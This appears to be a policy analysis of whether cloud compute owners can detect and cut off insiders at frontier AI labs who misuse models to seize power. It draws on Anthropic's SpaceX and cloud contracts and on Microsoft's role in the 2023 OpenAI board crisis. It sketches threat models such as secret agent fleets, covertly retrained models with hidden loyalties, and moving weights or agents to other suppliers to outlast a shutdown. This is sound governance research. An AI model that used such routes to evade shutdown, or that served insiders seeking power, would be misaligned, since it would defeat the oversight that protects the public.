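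Only one other customer accounted for more than 10% of the quarter's revenue. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that this customer's share was 16.6% and that it was probably several government agencies counted together. If so, Google paid less than 10%, and the two labs together paid less than 45%. SpaceX's whole AI division brought in $7.56 billion, slightly more than half of the revenue, but Gerut (2026) notes in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that this includes Musk's chatbot Grok and the social network X.

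The claim could well be true by December. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* explains that Google's machines were due only by September 30, so most of its rent would fall after the third quarter. Anthropic's rent should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, and estimates put Google's at $800 million to $920 million. SpaceX earned between $2.7 billion and $3.2 billion a month from everyone else in the third quarter. If that amount holds steady, the two labs will supply 55% to 60% of SpaceX's revenue that month.

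SpaceX has denied that it depends on Anthropic. In late May, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share offerings, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1 that the company could easily find other customers for the machines because AI chips were so scarce. If that is right, SpaceX could risk losing Anthropic as a customer by asking it hard questions. However, the lawyers were arguing that SpaceX did not have to publish the contracts, and the rent has more than doubled since then.

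SpaceX also needs the money. It spent $19.6 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, more than its revenue. According to Gerut, analysts expect its debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Losing Anthropic's rent for even a few months would strain its finances, and from early 2027 Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contracts on fairly short notice, which the three big clouds' minimums don't allow.

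### What the other customers would think

Cloud companies sell privacy as well as computing power. A bank, hospital or foreign government that stores its records on Amazon's machines relies on Amazon not to read them. If Amazon started examining what Anthropic's computing jobs were for, its other customers might reasonably worry that it would examine theirs too.

Sean reports that Amazon's cloud had about $578 billion of signed business still to deliver at the end of September, and that Anthropic's minimum commitment was about 19% of that. Other customers accounted for the rest, about $468 billion, so Amazon could lose more business by worrying them than by losing Anthropic.

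Customers would be much more alarmed if a compute owner read their data than if it compared power use or billing records, which it already has. An owner could also limit its checks to the few labs with frontier models and announce those checks in advance. But competitors could still advertise that they don't run such checks, and a lab that valued secrecy could switch to one of them.

### Reasons to look

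Under current American law, a compute owner has little reason to fear liability for failing to monitor its customers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the Islamic State use their services like anyone else. A cloud company could make a similar argument if an insider at a lab used the company's machines to commit a crime. The argument would be weaker if the company's staff had seen a warning sign and failed to pursue it, so a cautious lawyer might advise them not to look for warning signs.

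Banks have reason to monitor their customers because the law punishes them if they don't. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after criminals laundered money through its accounts for years. The threat of such fines explains much of what banks spend on monitoring. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required compute owners to check customers who rented enough machines to train the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

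Reputation is a stronger motive, though it mostly affects companies after a problem becomes public. A compute owner would be embarrassed if journalists discovered that a plot had run on its machines for six months, which gives it a reason to monitor its customers. The embarrassment would be worse if its engineers had noticed the plot after two months, so it also has a reason not to keep records of what they find.

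Competition gives some owners a more immediate reason. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop AI models, and each would want to know if a customer had secretly built one far better than theirs. The insider might also target these owners. If an executive's agents were looking for weaknesses in other people's software, they would probably examine the big clouds' software eventually, since so many governments and companies depend on it.

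A lab wants to guard against that curiosity, so Anthropic would want contracts that restrict such inspection even if all its leaders were honest.

Finally, a compute owner could lose a great deal if a customer's insiders seized power. The insiders would need its machines to keep their AI running, and might not respect its property rights for long. This motive is probably not negligible, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a customer's insiders will seize power and make the company worthless. Its expected loss is $3 billion a year. Monitoring that stopped one in eight such plots would save it an average of $375 million a year, enough to pay for a large team.

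A company is unlikely to do that calculation. Its managers would have no evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure and no way to show that their team had prevented anything. And most of the benefit would go to other people. If Amazon stopped a takeover, Microsoft and every citizen would be just as safe as Amazon, but only Amazon would have paid for the monitoring and offended its customer.

### Three customers that lost service

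Cloud companies have sometimes cut off customers over how those customers used their machines. Three well-known cases offer some evidence of what leads the companies to do this.

In November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables and moved its website to Amazon's servers to withstand attacks from hackers. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman contacted Amazon about the site on November 30, and Amazon removed it the next day. Amazon denied that the government's interest was the reason, and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing documents it did not own and putting people at risk. Journalists and politicians had already drawn attention to Amazon's hosting of the site, and WikiLeaks brought Amazon very little revenue.

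Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, in January 2021. Amazon had been complaining to Parler about violent posts since mid-November, and said it had sent 98 examples of posts encouraging violence. It announced the suspension on January 9, three days after rioters stormed the Capitol, and the site went down about a day later. Of the three cases, this is the closest to monitoring by the owner, but the posts were public, so Amazon could find them without access to Parler's machines. Parler was well known, but its bills were insignificant to Amazon's cloud business, which had $45 billion of revenue in 2020.

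The third case involved a much more important customer. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and its reporting partners revealed that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It continued most of its other work for the Israeli defense ministry.

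The Microsoft case is the most useful for judging how an owner might treat a frontier lab. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy promises. The investigators used Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records, without reading the unit's data. These records supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. So Microsoft already had some of the evidence, but did not put it together until journalists told it what to look for.

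None of the three cases began with an owner noticing something odd in a customer's power use, network traffic or bills. The cases are not a fair sample, because a cloud company that quietly confronted a customer would have no reason to announce it. They also involved public websites and a foreign army, which have more outside critics than an executive working in secret.

Cloud companies catch some misuse themselves. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people with stolen login keys were using its AI service to make harmful images, and it later sued them. But the paying customers were the victims, so they had good reason to welcome Microsoft's help. A compute owner might be almost as willing to act against a rogue engineer at a lab, who is in effect stealing the lab's compute. The owner would find it much harder to treat a chief executive as a thief, because a chief executive can usually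 say that the work is authorized.

### What the published terms forbid

The big cloud providers publish acceptable-use terms, which list what customers may not do with the machines. Amazon's terms prohibit illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence or other serious harm, and attacking other computer systems. Google's and Microsoft's are similar. The terms generally apply to everything that happens under the customer's account, so an insider could put the lab in breach even if nobody else there knew.

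The cloud companies' terms barely cover a customer misusing its own AI internally. If an executive secretly runs 5,000 copies of an unreleased model and they break into somebody's computers, that clearly violates the terms. If the copies only search for weaknesses or draft a political strategy, that may violate nothing except the lab's own rules, which the cloud company has not promised to enforce. The terms are even harder to apply to a team that secretly retrains the lab's model, because a lab may change its own models as it likes and the terms do not require the board's approval. The team might be defrauding the lab or its customers, but the cloud company could not object on those grounds unless it knew about the model's hidden loyalty.

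Cloud companies have separate terms for customers who use their AI services, and labs have usage policies for people who use their models. Neither is written to control what a lab's staff do with an unreleased model on rented machines.

Amazon's terms also allow but do not require it to investigate suspected violations. An owner that wants to act can read such general language broadly, as Amazon did when it relied on WikiLeaks' lack of ownership of the cables. Microsoft said its standard terms already prohibited the kind of mass surveillance the Guardian had described. But an owner can just as easily conclude that a lab's internal affairs are none of its business if it does not want to act.

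A frontier lab has probably also negotiated its own contract, which may be stricter or looser than the published terms. SpaceX did not file its agreements with Anthropic, so its filings do not show what Anthropic has promised not to do at Colossus. The lab's lawyers would have the full text, and would presumably hold the owner to it if the owner tried to cut the lab off for something the contract did not forbid.

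## When a compute owner may cut a lab off

A compute owner can usually stop a lab's machines within minutes by disabling the lab's account, disconnecting the servers from the network or switching off the power. Whether it has the right to do so depends mostly on the contract. An owner that cut off a lab without that right might have to pay damages, and a court might order it to turn the machines back on, so its managers would probably consult a lawyer first.

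At some sites, the lab's contract is with a different company from the one that can cut the power. At Abilene, Crusoe could presumably cut the power, but its obligations are to Oracle, which would have to explain the outage to OpenAI.

An owner can lawfully withhold machines in three ways, but normally only the first is quick enough for an emergency. It can suspend the service, which stops the machines for a while but leaves the contract in force. It can terminate the contract, usually after a period of notice. Or it can refuse to renew the contract, which requires no reason but may mean waiting years for it to expire. Google's agreement with Anthropic, for example, runs until July 2033.

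### Suspension on standard terms

Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend all or part of a customer's service as soon as it gives notice, if it decides that the customer has broken the agreement or poses a security risk to Amazon or anyone else. The customer still owes any fees that build up during the suspension. Under Google's standard terms, Google normally asks the customer to correct a violation and may suspend the service after 24 hours, though it can do so immediately in some emergencies.

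Parler sued Amazon after Amazon cut off its service in January 2021, arguing that it was owed 30 days to fix any breach before Amazon could end the contract. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because the agreement let Amazon terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. Under such terms, a compute owner can drop a customer the same day it finds a breach.

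A lab that has promised Amazon $110 billion would be unlikely to accept that. Its lawyers would probably ask for longer notice, a chance to fix any breach, and a short list of reasons for which Amazon could cut off its compute. These terms would protect the lab from arbitrary decisions by its supplier, but they would also give a dishonest executive more time.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic agreed

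More is public about Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX than about its other cloud contracts, partly because Elon Musk kept describing the SpaceX agreements on X. The companies signed the first one on May 3, 2026, and Anthropic announced it three days later without disclosing its price, length or termination terms.

Musk then explained, in posts reproduced in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), that he had agreed to the deal because he had spent a lot of time with senior people at Anthropic to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and they had impressed him. He added that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

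Nobody has confirmed that the contract contains such a right. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that it was not in the press release. Hajdari noted in *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* that Musk had set no threshold for harm, so the decision might be his alone.

Even if the contract includes Musk's condition, the condition is a poor check on insiders. It concerns the actions of Anthropic's AI rather than how someone at Anthropic uses it, and "engages in" suggests that the harm has already begun. SpaceX would have to stretch the wording to cover an executive's secret AI agents if they were only drafting a political strategy. Musk's vetting is also weak for this purpose, because he formed his opinion by talking to senior staff, the people a check on insiders most needs to cover.

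SpaceX published the first terms on May 20 in a draft prospectus. Anthropic would rent the machines until May 2029, but either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Eight days later Musk wrote that the deal was instead a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice on either side after that, according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the machines back, and he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp".

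The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* noted that the draft prospectus did not mention 180 days. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 described an initial period of three months, after which either side could give 90 days' notice. The deal would therefore last at least about 180 days, and Musk may have reached that figure by counting the notice period as part of the lease.

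SpaceX's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that either SpaceX or Anthropic could leave the deal "without adverse contractual consequences", and that SpaceX had negotiated for the termination clause because it wanted flexibility. Musk said in June that the companies might renew the deal at a different price "or it may end", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. By July he was also promising not to sabotage Anthropic, Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reported.

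Under the June terms, SpaceX could have left the deal by early November. But the companies enlarged the deal over the summer and fall and pushed back the earliest date either could leave. Anthropic's October prospectus describes two agreements. Neither side can cancel the first before January 2027 or the second before March, and each then requires 90 days' written notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX could end the first by early April and the second by the end of May.

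In early December 2026, SpaceX cannot yet give notice to end the agreements. It could presumably still end them over a serious breach, as most contracts allow, but neither company has published the terms for doing so.

From 2027, SpaceX will be in the unusual position of not needing to show that Anthropic has done anything wrong before giving notice. Musk could therefore act on a suspicion that would never convince a judge, which is useful against insiders because an owner will rarely have proof. He could equally give notice because he wanted the chips or had changed his mind about Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed in May, put the chance that the deal would survive two years at 80%, and thought the main risk was Musk's changeability rather than the wording of any clause.

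Anthropic may leave first. In November, after reports that it might stop renting from SpaceX in mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the machines back, though he expected the opposite (凤凰网, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*, 2026). Google, SpaceX's other big AI tenant, can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026).

Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up SpaceX's machines before any others, but notes that much of Anthropic's new capacity will come later. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or can still be canceled. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. If SpaceX ended the first agreement in April, Anthropic might be short of machines for months. SpaceX could therefore put a lot of pressure on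 Anthropic in the spring of 2027, whether or not it had a good reason.

### The other suppliers' rights

Anthropic has much less freedom to leave its three big cloud suppliers. It can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though Zinner reports that Anthropic can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement that cover machines Microsoft never delivered.

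These are Anthropic's rights, and the suppliers' may be quite different. A contract can bind a customer for ten years and still let the supplier suspend service within hours. Rijo lists the prospectus's 33 exhibits, none of which is a cloud service contract. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and a chip lease, all heavily redacted. SpaceX did not file its agreements either.

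| Supplier | When Anthropic may leave | When the supplier may terminate | When the supplier may suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other | The same | Not public |
| Google | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix | Not public | Not public |
| Amazon | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix | Not public | Not public |
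| Microsoft | After a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; undelivered capacity can go separately | Not public | Not public |

The last column matters most for stopping an insider, and it is blank for every supplier. Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon could cut off Anthropic's compute immediately or would have to give a month's notice. Anthropic's directors could find out by asking for the contracts.

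### Ninety days against a few weeks

Ninety days' notice gives an honest customer reasonable time to move its work, but it is far too long in an emergency. A small team might secretly retrain a model in days. If SpaceX detected this on the first day and gave notice on the second, the team would still finish almost three months before the notice period ended.

The executive with 5,000 secret agents needs longer, but could also get a lot done in 90 days. Working around the clock, the agents would put in 10.8 million hours, about as many as 5,400 full-time workers do in a year. At the moment, the wait would be longer than 90 days. If SpaceX discovered the agents in early December 2026 and had no right to suspend the service, it would have to wait about four months to get out of even the first agreement.

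Giving notice also warns the suspect, because a supplier would normally send it to the lab's management. The executive would learn that someone was suspicious and exactly how much time was left before the cutoff.

A notice of termination is hard to keep quiet. Anthropic's board and investors would want to know why the company was about to lose one of its largest suppliers. The 90-day clause may therefore be more useful for alerting them to a problem than for cutting off compute. A supplier could get some of the same effect by threatening to give notice unless the lab's directors, and not just its managers, explained what the lab was using the machines for.

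A court can act much faster. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the day someone requests it, sometimes without hearing the other side first. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days and would protect a supplier that obeyed it from most claims of breach. But someone with standing to sue, such as the lab itself or the government, would have to bring the case and have evidence.

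### Taking the model elsewhere

Even an immediate shutdown may come too late to contain a finished model. Labs do not usually publish the sizes of their models, but the weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes and fit on one portable drive. Copying them to another data center over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take less than three minutes.

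SpaceX's draft prospectus specified that Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, according to a passage quoted in poweredbyai.app's *how long is anthropics lease with spacex opinions vary*. In an ordinary termination, Anthropic would naturally use the notice period to copy them to other suppliers, along with any hidden loyalty an insider had planted in one of the models.

A shutdown is more effective against the executive's agents than against a model that the team has already altered, because the agents can't run without machines. But Anthropic already has machines elsewhere. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" from several suppliers. An executive who controlled the software that assigns jobs could use it to move the agents to Google or Amazon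 as soon as SpaceX's machines were shut off. The move would be slower if the unreleased model doesn't yet have a version for their chips.

If every supplier cut the lab off, the executive would have to find machines somewhere else. Replacing 50,000 H100-equivalents quickly and secretly would be very hard. Finding 500 would be much easier, and at ten per agent, that would be enough to keep 50 of the 5,000 agents running.

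### A blunt remedy

A shutdown would mostly stop legitimate use. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* describes how, before the deal, Anthropic had to cap customers' use of Claude in each five-hour period and add extra limits at busy times. Its main services were still down about 0.9% of the time, or almost 80 hours a year. Anthropic used the new machines to relax those limits. If it suddenly lost the machines, millions of people who had done nothing wrong would probably notice within hours.

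If only one compute owner cuts a lab off, the insider might be the last person affected. Suppose SpaceX supplies half of a lab's machines, and the agents an insider is secretly running use 4% of the total. If SpaceX withdrew all its machines, the agents would need 8% of what was left. An executive who allocated the remaining machines could keep all the agents running and give customers less computing power. A partial cut-off therefore does little unless it happens to remove the machines the insider is using, or the lab's honest staff take control of the rest.

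Suppliers have some narrower options than cutting off the whole lab. Amazon's standard terms allow it to suspend part of a service, and a cloud company can disconnect one group of servers without touching the others. If the team was retraining its model on 800 servers, the supplier could use the traffic between them to identify which ones to isolate. The secret agents would be harder to single out, since they might be scattered among machines doing ordinary work.

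Disconnecting suspicious machines from outside networks is often better than cutting their power. Either step would stop the AI agents running on them from attacking other people's computers or sending copies of themselves elsewhere, but cutting the power would also erase the machines' memory, which investigators might need to find out what the agents had been doing. Disconnection would cause little trouble on a cluster used only for research, but on one that serves the public it would stop the service, just as cutting the power would.

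A cloud company that sells a lab's model on machines it runs itself could also suspend only the machines that the lab controls. Amazon, for example, could do this to Anthropic and keep serving Claude to its own customers. Those customers would keep most of their service, while an executive at Anthropic could no longer use Amazon's machines for secret projects. This would not help if the team had altered the released model, because Amazon would then be keeping the dangerous copies running.

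Financial penalties are milder than a cutoff. According to Rijo, the interest rate on Broadcom's notes rises from 9% to 13% for any issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". That gives Anthropic a reason to keep its promises, but it would hardly deter an insider, since the lab would pay the extra interest.

The best remedy for a rogue engineer is usually for the lab to cancel the engineer's login, which takes minutes and affects nobody else. A supplier can help by telling the lab which machines to check. Against a chief executive, the nearest equivalent is for the board to instruct the supplier to stop some of the lab's machines. A customer can always ask for this, so Amazon would not need a contractual right to suspend anything if Anthropic itself made the request. But Amazon would need to know whose instructions counted as Anthropic's, and if the board and the chief executive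 were fighting, both might claim to speak for the company.

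## Microsoft's compute and the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, when OpenAI trained and ran all its models on Microsoft's cloud, its board and its chief executive, Sam Altman, fought over who ran the company. The board fired Altman on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board. Nobody had accused Altman of using AI to seize power, but this is probably the closest a compute owner has come to deciding who leads a frontier lab.

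### Five days

A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors owed their first duty to humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever wrote a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating a poor environment for developing AI safely, according to court coverage in Piedmont Exedra, a California news site. He and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman.

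The directors fired Altman on November 17. The technology news site GeekWire has reconstructed the events from court exhibits. The night before, the directors had told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. Murati called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The board gave Microsoft no notice, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. In public, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman, who had also lost his board seat, and the head of research resigned within hours.

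On Saturday, Microsoft was working with other investors to bring Altman back, The Japan Times (2023) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Microsoft was also preparing in case the effort failed. That evening Nadella sent Altman a message in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning.

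The talks broke down on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), he promised them "the resources needed for their success" and said he looked forward to working with Shear.

By Monday afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter of protest, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Staff were threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft.

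On Tuesday, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask whom they would accept on a new board. The messages became public with the names blacked out, but GeekWire later obtained a fuller version. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was too risky. Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", and Nadella asked for a call with Summers. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a technology executive.

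### What Microsoft could offer or withhold

Microsoft had several kinds of influence over OpenAI, and compute was only one of them.

OpenAI had changed compute suppliers when it was smaller. It dropped Amazon for Microsoft in 2016, and the next year used Google's machines for a project that Microsoft considered too expensive. By 2023 it had tens of millions of users and GPUs were scarce, so it could not switch quickly. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) pointed out that Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing unless the board reinstated Altman. OpenAI might have had a good legal case, but Microsoft could have done serious damage before a court heard it.

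SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* described how Microsoft could have given compute to Altman's new team without cutting OpenAI off. SemiAnalysis believed Microsoft was on course to give OpenAI many more machines than their contract required, including a site in Arizona with over 75,000 GPUs. Microsoft could have sent the surplus to the new team instead. A compute owner can do this without suspending service or breaking any promise, so a lab's contractual protections against a sudden cutoff would not help.

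OpenAI was also counting on Microsoft's money. *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of what it promised in January 2023, and that a large part of the total was to come as cloud computing, in installments. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022, so it needed both the money and the compute. Because so much of the investment was cloud computing, Microsoft would largely have been threatening OpenAI's compute if it had threatened to withhold the investment.

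Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology that would let it keep running OpenAI's existing models on its own servers if the partnership collapsed. It had built those models into Windows and Office, so if it had lacked these rights, it could hardly have cut off OpenAI without disabling some of its own products. The license made a cutoff less damaging to Microsoft and a threat of one more credible.

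In an interview during the crisis, on the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023), Nadella said that Microsoft had the people, computers and data to carry on alone. He was reassuring Microsoft's customers that they would be fine even if OpenAI disappeared. He also said of OpenAI that Microsoft's engineers were "below them, above them, around them", building the infrastructure and tuning the software that its models ran on.

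Nadella's case was strong on compute and existing models but weaker on people, since many of those who knew how to build the next model still worked at OpenAI. SemiAnalysis did not know whether Microsoft could freely use OpenAI's training data and code, and guessed that doing without them would delay Altman's new team by four to six months. In court in May 2026, Nadella made Microsoft sound less self-sufficient. GeekWire quotes him as testifying that it had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had diverted scarce machines from its own AI researchers to supply OpenAI.

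The job offer was the only leverage Microsoft plainly used. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, mostly to match the pay and shares that staff would give up. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had offered up to $29 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

Compute made that offer much more attractive. SemiAnalysis thought that if Altman had founded a new company, he would have lost more than a year and struggled to find enough machines to train a competitive model. Microsoft could supply them almost immediately. So its machines probably affected the outcome by giving Altman's supporters somewhere to go, even if Microsoft never interfered with the ones OpenAI was using.

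### Whether Microsoft threatened to withhold compute

The closest thing to evidence of a threat is a Forbes story from the Saturday of the crisis, which relied on several anonymous sources. According to the summary in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), some of OpenAI's investors planned to team up with Microsoft and threaten the board with lawsuits and the loss of computing resources. The story does not establish that Microsoft agreed or that anybody delivered the threat.

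A lawsuit revealed much more. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, arguing that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, many of which became public in January 2026. Its detailed account of the five days mentions no message from Microsoft threatening to switch off OpenAI's machines, although Musk's lawyers had selected the exhibits to support his claims and such a message would have helped them greatly.

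The reported testimony doesn't mention a threat from Microsoft either. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman and then to bring him back, said he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He did not attribute the change to a threat from Microsoft, at least in Piedmont Exedra's account.

The published reporting on the case contains no evidence that Microsoft threatened to withhold compute. This doesn't prove that it made no threat, since the executives often spoke by phone and the exhibits are only part of the record. The directors also knew that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's machines, so Microsoft may not have needed to remind them. SemiAnalysis called Nadella's first public statement, which mentioned Microsoft's "full access to everything we need", a "thinly veiled threat", but that phrase sounds more like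 a claim that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI than a warning about its servers.

### Whose side the compute owner took

The episode gives some support to the view that compute owners can act as a check on a lab's insiders. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on its chief executive, yet it helped to reverse the board's most important decision within five days. A supplier with that much influence could presumably also seriously obstruct a corrupt executive.

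The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA found that Microsoft had been an "influential actor, rather than driver of these events" in Altman's return. The staff's threat to leave was at least as important as Microsoft's compute in bringing him back.

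But Microsoft's influence favored the chief executive, whom the board was supposed to oversee. A board that asked a compute owner for records or a shutdown would need the owner to trust it over the executive. In 2023 OpenAI's board said it could not trust its chief executive, and Microsoft offered him a job, machines and a say in discussions about who should replace the directors.

Microsoft had commercial reasons for this. Nadella said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to "go to our competition". He admitted at trial that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their links to Microsoft's rivals. In January 2023, Smith had told Microsoft's own board that its $13 billion investment could return $92 billion. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) argued that Microsoft had done very well out of the crisis. It kept its partner,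 expected fewer surprises, and avoided the antitrust trouble that hiring OpenAI's whole staff might have caused.

Nadella's defense is that the board had given him very little to go on. He testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, and called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff on Saturday that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about safety or security. But Microsoft's Scott had a theory, which he gave in an email on Sunday morning. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces part of it. Scott wrote that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, partly, he thought, because OpenAI's products were getting GPUs that its researchers wanted. Few suppliers would have abandoned a successful chief executive over a dispute about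 allocating GPUs.

Nadella also said he was trying to hold OpenAI together. According to The American Bazaar, he was "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", which would have hurt both companies. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views on directors and that the board was free to ignore them. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety, Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem.

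The fear of a mass departure was reasonable. The Verge reported on Saturday, a day before Microsoft announced its offer, that the board had already missed a deadline for avoiding mass resignations. But Microsoft increased the danger it was protecting OpenAI from, because promising jobs at a company with enough chips to continue the work made leaving much easier.

The defense is fairly convincing as an account of what Nadella knew, which is worrying if Microsoft's compute is supposed to be a check on insiders. If the board had discovered an executive's 5,000 secret copies of an unreleased model, and had said little in public to avoid tipping off his accomplices, Microsoft would have seen much the same vague statement, popular leader and staff revolt. It would again have had a strong financial reason to want him back.

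Microsoft's closeness to OpenAI did not give it useful warning of the chief executive's dismissal. By 2023 Microsoft had negotiated the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reports, and its engineers knew OpenAI's systems well. But this technical knowledge gave Microsoft no insight into what OpenAI's directors thought of their chief executive, and the dismissal surprised Nadella.

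Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI under both Murati and Shear, and there is no report that it disobeyed a board instruction about the compute it supplied. The board apparently never asked it to stop a particular job or hand over records of what had been running. Microsoft might have agreed to such a narrow request even while it campaigned for Altman's return.

### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI loosened

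Microsoft never again had OpenAI so completely on its own machines. It gave up exclusivity in stages:

| Period | Where OpenAI could get compute | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to January 2025 | Microsoft only, apart from waivers for extra capacity | Exclusive license, with an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| From January 2025 | Other suppliers for new capacity, if Microsoft declined to provide it | The same |
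| From October 2025 | Any supplier, though products that other companies' software connects to stayed on Microsoft's cloud | License to models and products until 2032, now including AGI |
| After the 2026 amendment | Any supplier, for all products | License no longer exclusive |

The first change came after OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft was supplying. In its decision, the CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's falling reliance on Microsoft for compute. By then Microsoft had also given up its right to an observer on OpenAI's board, which it had gained only after the crisis.

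The October 2025 changes were part of a larger restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a more conventional company. Microsoft had leverage here too, this time from a contract: its 2019 agreement gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, though not over the choice of chief executive. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval quickly. Microsoft received 27% of the company and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. In return, it gave up the right to be OpenAI's first choice for new capacity. Six days later, OpenAI signed its $38 billion deal with Amazon.

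The restructuring also reduced the OpenAI board's leverage over Microsoft. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have lost its rights to later models if the board declared that OpenAI had achieved AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Now an independent panel must confirm any declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the models even if the panel confirms one.

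By May 2026 the companies had amended their agreement again and limited the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. Muppidi and Holmes, in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, calculate that OpenAI might have owed as much as $135 billion by 2030 without the limit, compared with a maximum of about $38 billion with it. Microsoft therefore has less to gain from OpenAI's growth than before, though it still owns a large stake.

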